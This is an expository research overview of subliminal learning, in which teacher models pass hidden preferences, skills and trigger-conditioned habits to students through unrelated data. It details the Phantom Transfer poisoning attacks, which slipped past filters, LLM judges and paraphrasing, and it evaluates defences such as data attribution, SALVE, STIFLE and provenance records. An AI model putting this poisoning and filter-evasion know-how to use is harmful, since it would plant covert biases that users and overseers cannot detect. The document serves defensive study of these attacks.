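In the best-known experiment, a system prompt tells a teacher model that owls are its favourite animal and that it thinks about them all the time. The teacher receives a few random numbers and continues the sequence. A filter discards any answer that is not a correctly formatted list of numbers. The student, a copy of the same model without the system prompt, trains on the remaining lists and afterwards names the owl as its favourite animal more often. A control student trains on lists from a teacher without the system prompt, because training on numbers alone could change how a model answers such questions.

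Cloud and colleagues reported that the effect could transmit misaligned behaviour as well as preferences for animals, and that it occurred with program code and written-out reasoning as well as numbers. Their main experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4.1, which is no longer available, so later tests have used open models. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) ran the most direct replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Using 10,000 lists per student, they confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, in Gemma 3, but found almost none in Ministral 8B.

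The strength of the effect also varied with the preference. The Qwen control named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06 percent of answers, while the student whose teacher was prompted to favour him did so in about 78 percent. With elephants, dogs and tigers, the student named the animal less often than the control did.

Cloud and colleagues found that language models could not infer the animal from the lists. In the replication, a simple classifier compared one list from a biased teacher with one from the control and picked the biased teacher's list 53 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent.

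Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that skills and conditional habits can also pass through unrelated data. They trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 44.1 percent, while a control's stayed at 26.6. Another teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student trained only on number sequences, but answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and none with men's. That training used the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the text in an ordinary log.

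### Why closely related models share more

The number experiment failed when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on lists from GPT-4.1. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why the starting model matters. Suppose the teacher and student began with the same weights, and a small change τ then turned one copy into the teacher. For an input *x*, let *J*(*x*) contain the rate at which each output changes with each weight. The two models' outputs differ by about *J*(*x*)τ. In a simplified version of the argument, a small training step of size η that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by:

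Δ = η *J*(*x*)ᵀ *J*(*x*) τ

The part of this step that points towards the teacher is proportional to:

τ · Δ = η ‖*J*(*x*)τ‖²

This can't be negative, whatever *x* is about. A sufficiently small step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise the theorem in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. If the student starts from different weights, its rates of change differ from the teacher's, so the guarantee no longer holds.

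The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will transfer. Suppose a model has two weights, τ is (1, 2), and the output rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. With η at 0.1, the student moves by (0.3, −0.1). Its distance from the teacher falls from 2.24 to 2.21, even though its second weight moves away from the teacher's. A preference that depended on the second weight would not transfer. The theorem also applies only to a teacher whose weights have changed, so it doesn't cover one that has only been prompted.

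*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compares the activations of prompted teachers and their students. The prompt shifted the teacher's activations largely in one direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Removing this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect. Different models represent the same preference with different directions, which would explain why numbers from one model have little effect on another.

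### What the filters missed in Phantom Transfer

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, replaced the numbers with ordinary instructions, such as explaining a term or making a list. A teacher model prompted to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, wrote short answers. Filters removed answers that mentioned the target or showed any liking for it. The remaining answers seemed to teach only brevity, but student models trained on them often named the target when asked for a favourite.

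The researchers tried eleven defences, including a control that removed a random tenth of the data. Some defences compared word frequencies with those in other datasets, and others asked a language model to find suspicious examples. Both kinds included a version for a defender who knew exactly how the attack worked. None of these versions flagged more than 5.8 percent of the poisoned examples, while the less informed ones flagged 3.6 and 7.8 percent of a clean dataset. The language-model judge had found every poisoned example in several older attacks.

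The other defences rewrote every answer with another model, looked for statistical outliers, or used a classifier trained on real poisoned examples. These are the percentages of questions for which GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after some of the defences:

| Target | Random tenth removed | Informed word count | Informed judge | Paraphrasing | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66 | 68 | 46 | 32 | 34 |
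| Ronald Reagan | 78 | 84 | 68 | 24 | 56 |
| Stalin | 59 | 57 | 55 | 22 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 36 | 34 | 32 | 52 | 36 |

Paraphrasing more than halved three of the four rates here, though it had less effect on the full GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the judge and paraphrasing marginal, which is too pessimistic about paraphrasing. Each rate comes from about 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, students trained on clean data almost never named the targets. Only the classifier stopped an attack completely, and it had the unrealistic advantage of training on all four targets.

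Unlike the number lists, these answers affected models from other families. Data from Gemma 3, which also wrote the data behind the table, made Llama 3.1 name Reagan in 74 percent of answers and Qwen3 in 96 percent, but the newer Gemma 4 in only 6 percent. The researchers suggest that models learn similar associations between wording and places or people from the text they first train on. One answer that the judge removed from the British data listed "bin liners" among things people forget for a party. Fainter cues like this could get past the judge and survive paraphrasing. Blank and colleagues' explanation may not apply here, because adding a single direction to a teacher's activations mostly failed to reproduce the attack.

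### Retraining on a model's own answers

When a service retrains on its logs, teacher and student are closely related, because each checkpoint learns from answers that an earlier one wrote. Suppose an operator's system prompt tells the assistant to favour the operator's own brand of tools, but its staff use the assistant mainly to tidy spreadsheets. The logged answers contain only formulas and figures. If the developer removes the prompt and trains on these answers, the assistant might start recommending the brand to other operators' customers, and reading the logs would not reveal why. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes learning from a prompted teacher as a form of context distillation that uses questions unrelated to the prompt.

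These results all come from models trained for the experiments, usually on data from a single biased teacher, rather than from deployed systems. Pooled logs would probably have a weaker effect. In Phantom Transfer, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors with a trigger phrase. If hidden preferences do depend on share, an operator with 1 percent of the traffic would have little influence, but one that supplied most of the data for a specialised adapter could have a lot.

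*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons for doubt. Student models picked up preferences from number lists when the researchers trained a low-rank adapter of a suitable size, but not when they trained all the weights. The preference also depended on the system prompt. After training under Qwen's default prompt, one student named the wolf in 50.4 percent of answers under that prompt, 19.9 percent under a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT, and 12.9 percent with no system prompt. On this evidence, Cursor's practice of updating all of Composer's weights would be safer than updating a shared adapter. However, Composer learns by reinforcement learning, and none of these students did.

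The failures may also depend on details of training that a developer could change without thinking of this risk. Two Llama 3 models hardly changed after training on number lists. But when Hu, Koyejo and Potts added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the table that converts tokens into numbers, both models picked up the preference.

Choosing which answers to train on can have a similar effect, even if no biased teacher wrote them. The same researchers used a small model to select 25,000 pairs from a real preference dataset of about 740,000. They kept pairs whose preferred answer the model favoured more strongly when a prompt told it to be sycophantic. The selected pairs look unrelated to sycophancy, but preference tuning on them made all five student models more sycophantic, including four unrelated to the small model. A developer that uses a biased model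 to choose which logs to keep might therefore pass on that model's bias.

### Tracing the cause without reading it

Training data attribution does not depend on what an example appears to be about, so it might work where inspection fails. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this on three models with three animals each. They ranked number lists, or individual tokens within them, by estimated influence, then compared students trained on the top and bottom tenths. On their scale, 1 means the two students differed as much as a fully trained student and an untrained one, and 0 means no difference.

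EK-FAC, the approximation to influence functions, scored between 0.25 and 1.30 when it ranked tokens. When it ranked whole lists, its score was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine cases. Comparing only the directions of gradients, as LESS does, had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings. In one favourable case, training on the top tenth of tokens made Qwen prefer dogs as strongly as training on the whole dataset did, but the ranking worked much less well for elephants. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences.

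The best signal came from tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Finding these tokens requires comparing several such teachers. Attribution also requires a known behaviour to start from, such as answering "dog", but the developer of a contaminated model may not know what to look for.

Two newer methods try to identify the hidden trait. One of them, SALVE, by Hu, Koyejo and Potts, searches for the system prompt under which the original model would have been most likely to write the data. In 18 of 20 runs on number lists, the recovered prompt named the teacher's favourite animal; one described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". When the researchers mixed in unrelated lists, SALVE could name the animal at about the same concentrations at which the data still changed a student. It was much less reliable when they had created the preference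 by altering the teacher's activations. Pooled logs come from many prompts, and nobody has shown that SALVE can separate those prompts.

STIFLE, by Egan and colleagues, trains copies of a model on several datasets from the same teacher and compares the changes in weights. A hidden preference should change each copy in about the same way, while the changes from learning different tasks vary. In the simplest case, the method divides the average change in each direction by its variance across the copies. A preference with an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.1 scores 10, while a skill with an average change of 5 and a variance of 10 scores 0.5.

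The researchers used ten tasks to find a direction whose removal suppressed the preference with little loss of performance. When they greatly amplified the direction, the model mentioned the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, so a person could discover what the direction represented. However, they tested only Qwen2.5-7B with small adapters, and the method returns a direction even if there is no hidden trait. To apply the method to customer logs, a developer would need to group answers by the prompt that produced them.

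### Records of the generating model and prompt

Number lists from different teachers look alike, so the developer has to record each example's source when the model writes it. The record should include the checkpoint, any adapter, the system prompt and any memory entries the model received. If another model rewrote the example, the record should name that model too, because paraphrasing did not reliably remove the signal.

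With such a record, a developer who notices an unexplained preference can search for its source. Suppose the training answers came from 1,000 system prompts and one of them caused the preference. The developer could isolate it in about ten rounds by training small adapters on the answers from half the remaining prompts at a time. If the effect depends on the prompt's share of the data, it would also become easier to see each round, because that share would roughly double. This works less well when several prompts have the same effect. The developer could also put the original prompts back into the training examples, as in inoculation prompting, which Egan and colleagues list among the existing ways to prevent subliminal transfer.

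A provenance record alone does not show that anything is wrong. If the preference is already in an older checkpoint's weights, every answer from that checkpoint may pass it on, whatever the prompt. A record from an outside supplier may also be false. Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend combining provenance with checks on whole datasets and tests of the trained model.

In their tests, when models were asked direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", a judging model reported a problem in every evaluation of a model with a hidden preference for Reagan, but also in 30 percent of evaluations of a clean model. If one update in a hundred carried such a preference, this check would flag about 31 of the hundred, and only one of those flags would be correct. Petri, an automated auditing program, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one.

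The choice of test prompts matters as much as the choice of questions. Nief and colleagues' results suggest testing each checkpoint under the system prompts used in its training data as well as the default one. Conditional behaviour is even harder to find, and direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, a test with only men's names in its prompts would have found no French.
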